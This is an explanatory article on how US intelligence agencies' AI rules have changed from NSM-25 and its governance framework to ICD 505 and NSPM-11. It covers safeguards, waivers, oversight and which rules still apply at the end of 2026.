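Since December 2022, a section of the U.S. Code, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, has required the director to keep the intelligence community's AI policies consistent with the principles and framework "or any successor guidance". A director can therefore replace the guidance, but the legal requirement would remain even if a president rescinded a memorandum.

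### The 2024 pledge

Raman told the March 2024 conference, "I cannot stress enough how important getting governance right is to us," GovConWire reported. She said the CIA was "working hard to ensure our adherence" to Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued in October 2023.

At that point, the rules that mattered most for the CIA's intelligence work did not yet exist. The order left AI in national security systems, which include the government's intelligence and military computer systems, largely to a later memorandum. Raman said the memorandum would address the "unique challenges developing and governing AI in the national security space". It was a presidential document, so the CIA more likely contributed to a White House draft than wrote it, though GovConWire's wording suggests that the agency was writing it.

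Seven months later, on 24 October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, which told agencies to adopt AI quickly while protecting rights, privacy and safety. Most of the working rules were in a companion document, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

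### What NSM-25's framework required

The framework banned some uses outright. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not remove the human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the bans required keeping a human in the loop for ordinary intelligence work.

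The framework's rules on intelligence analysis covered work done entirely by AI. An agency could not distribute analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without clearly warning readers that it was produced that way. Using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished analysis was also presumed to be "high impact", which triggered minimum safeguards.

Other high-impact uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist to inform a decision that could affect their liberty or job. More generally, a use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including to national security or civil liberties.

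Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to complete a written assessment of its purpose, benefits and possible failures. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, and set up processes to reduce overreliance, including automation bias. Human oversight had to be "appropriate", with clear accountability for decisions. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following these practices.

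The safeguards probably did not cover much of the everyday use that Raman described. If an analyst reads an AI summary and then writes the assessment, AI is not the sole means of producing the assessment, and the summary may not be a principal basis for any risky decision. The framework encouraged agencies to apply the safeguards to such uses but did not require it.

The CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report is a better test of the framework because Ellis announced it in April 2026, when NSM-25 was still in force. If AI produced the report alone, as some news accounts suggest, the framework allowed the CIA to distribute it if readers got a warning and the agency followed or formally waived the safeguards. If an analyst did a substantial part of the work, neither requirement necessarily applied. Whether the report carried a warning does not appear to be public.

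### Waivers and who checked them

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular system, but not the bans. The officer had to consult officials such as the agency's civil liberties staff and explain in writing why following the safeguard would increase certain risks, seriously damage national security or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer could not delegate the decision, so at the CIA whoever held Raman's post would have had to make it.

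That arrangement could put the chief AI officer's two main duties, promoting AI and managing its risks, in conflict. The framework called for an evaluation by a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system, "to the extent practicable", but it named the chief AI officer as a possible reviewer. Raman's office ran shared infrastructure for the agency's models, so she could have found it hard to independently review some of the systems on it.

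Most of the other checks were also inside the executive branch. Chief AI officers reported waivers to their agency's leaders and to the president's national security adviser. Outsiders got less information. Civil liberties officers had to describe the waivers in reports to Congress, and ODNI had to publish the total number of waivers in the intelligence community each year. The public could have learned how many waivers were granted, but not which systems they covered or why.

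Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public description of a system's weaknesses would help foreign intelligence services. But people outside the agency, such as a congressional committee or an inspector with the right clearance, could still examine a classified system. NSM-25's framework did not require their approval for a high-impact use or a waiver.

### How the rules reached the CIA

NSM-25 gave ODNI 180 days to issue guidance for the whole intelligence community. Avril Haines, then the director, signed ICD 505 after 85 days, on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office.

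ODNI's directive required the community's chief AI officer to set up a common system for managing AI risks. Under section D.5.b, that system had to include NSM-25's use restrictions and minimum safeguards, though the chief AI officer could add more. This section applied even to free public AI tools, which the rest of the directive mostly exempted. Agencies could waive safeguards but had to report each waiver to the chief AI officer within three days unless told otherwise.

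Section D.3.d of the directive also requires each agency to develop safeguards for civil liberties and privacy that include, at a minimum, following the intelligence community's guidance on AI ethics. The directive gives the 2020 principles and framework "or successor documents" as examples of that guidance.

### What Trump changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NSM-25, a separate document, remained in effect for another 16 months. The new administration apparently saw no urgent need to remove the AI rules. It amended ICD 505 to reflect several of Trump's orders, mostly on diversity and gender, but the amended text still refers to NSM-25 and even to the revoked order.

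On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Its section on accountability forbids national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. This is consistent with Raman's view that people take on the risk, and with ICD 505, which makes individual personnel accountable too.

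NSPM-11 is much less detailed than the framework it replaced. It requires that AI be tested and that it be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. An agency could meet that definition by watching a system as it runs, without anyone approving its output in advance. The memorandum has no rule on analysis produced solely by AI and no list of high-impact uses.

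NSPM-11 requires a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, which may restore some of that detail. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue the policy. The policy and a classified annex were both due on 3 September 2026. No published version of the policy seems to exist. It could be late, or officials could have issued it without making it public.

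The new policy is supposed to match the rules for ordinary federal agencies as far as is appropriate. Those rules, in the budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, still require agencies to test and assess high-impact AI. A policy that followed them closely would therefore restore a good part of the old approach. NSPM-11 also required standard testing methods, a risk management strategy and a training curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October.

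### What still applies

| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ODNI's 2020 ethics principles and framework | Probably in force, with support in law |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| NSM-25 and its framework | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| ICD 505 | Probably in force, but partly dependent on NSM-25 |
| NSPM-11 | In force, with no public version of its governance policy |

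The status of ICD 505 is the least clear of these. The June rescission cancelled guidance "associated" with NSM-25, which could include ICD 505. ODNI wrote the directive after NSM-25 called for such guidance, and one of its stated purposes is to advance NSM-25's goals.

There is a stronger case that the directive survives. It takes its legal authority from acts of Congress and an older executive order on intelligence, and does not list NSM-25 among its authorities. Under NSPM-11, agencies must also update their existing policies after the new guidance comes out, which implies that at least some of those policies stay in place until then.

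Public lists of directives don't settle whether ICD 505 still applies. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, still included ICD 505 in July 2026 with no note of withdrawal, although it marks two diversity directives as withdrawn. But the list omits ODNI's amendment to ICD 505, so its keepers could have missed a withdrawal too. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, included ICD 505 in April, before NSPM-11. A July copy also includes it, but it is on the office's archive site.

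Even if ICD 505 remains in force, it is unclear what an agency must now do to comply with Section D.5.b, which takes its minimum safeguards from documents that Trump has rescinded. The community's chief AI officer could resolve this by keeping the old safeguards as ODNI's own rules. The sections on personal accountability, labelling and sourcing don't depend on NSM-25, so they should be unaffected.

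There is stronger reason to think the ethics principles still apply, because the 2022 law mentions them by name. In July 2026, an intelligence community web page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed both the principles and the ethics framework. That listing is weak evidence on its own, since the page also listed NSM-25's framework a month after it was rescinded.

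The same law preserves some of what Raman described, whatever happens to the memoranda. It requires each intelligence agency to have a chief AI officer, so the post Raman holds or used to hold no longer depends on Biden's order. Amendments from December 2025 require agency heads to track how well their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. The amendments also require testing standards for common uses such as machine translation, one of the tasks Raman said was suitable for AI. But the law does not require a person to review each result.

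ODNI may already be preparing replacements. Defense One reported in March 2026 that the office was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI (*ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*). The most visible changes since NSPM-11 have been to organisation and purchasing. The National Security Agency is planning an AI centre, and the CIA has opened an office as a single contact point for technology companies (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*).

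### The dispute over safeguards

The administration argues that the earlier rules slowed agencies down. NSPM-11 blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". The complaint about delay has some merit. Written assessments, realistic testing and outside review all take time, and with more than 300 AI projects at the CIA, they would have meant a lot of work even if only a small share of the systems were high-impact.

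But NSPM-11 gives no example of a useful system that the safeguards delayed or blocked. NSM-25 also aimed for speed. It warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" and ordered changes to make buying AI faster. The CIA's best-documented delays, which Ratcliffe described in June 2026, were in purchasing and security assessment. Removing NSM-25's safeguards would not obviously shorten either.

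The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues the opposite in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. It says NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. On the text alone, EPIC is right about the lack of detail. Its ban on unlawful surveillance, which was already illegal, doesn't specify which uses of AI are unlawful.

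The same objection applies to some of NSM-25's bans, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing free speech. The more important losses are the rules that went beyond existing law or set out a procedure, including the warning on analysis based only on AI and the assessment before high-impact uses of AI. ICD 505's labelling rule, which has exceptions, would only partly replace the warning.

Other reactions were more favourable. Rocco, writing for the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the plans to update military AI policy and hire technical experts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two of the council's experts discussed the memorandum's strengths and shortcomings and what Congress should do next.

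NSPM-11 adds little outside oversight and limits one possible source of outside pressure. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has a strong reason for this, because a supplier could otherwise shut down a system during an operation. But a company that discovered misuse of its model would also have less power to stop it.

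The next review will also come from inside the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for both ICD 505 and the ethics principles. He also leads a White House task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Trump announced the task force in early October 2026, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027.
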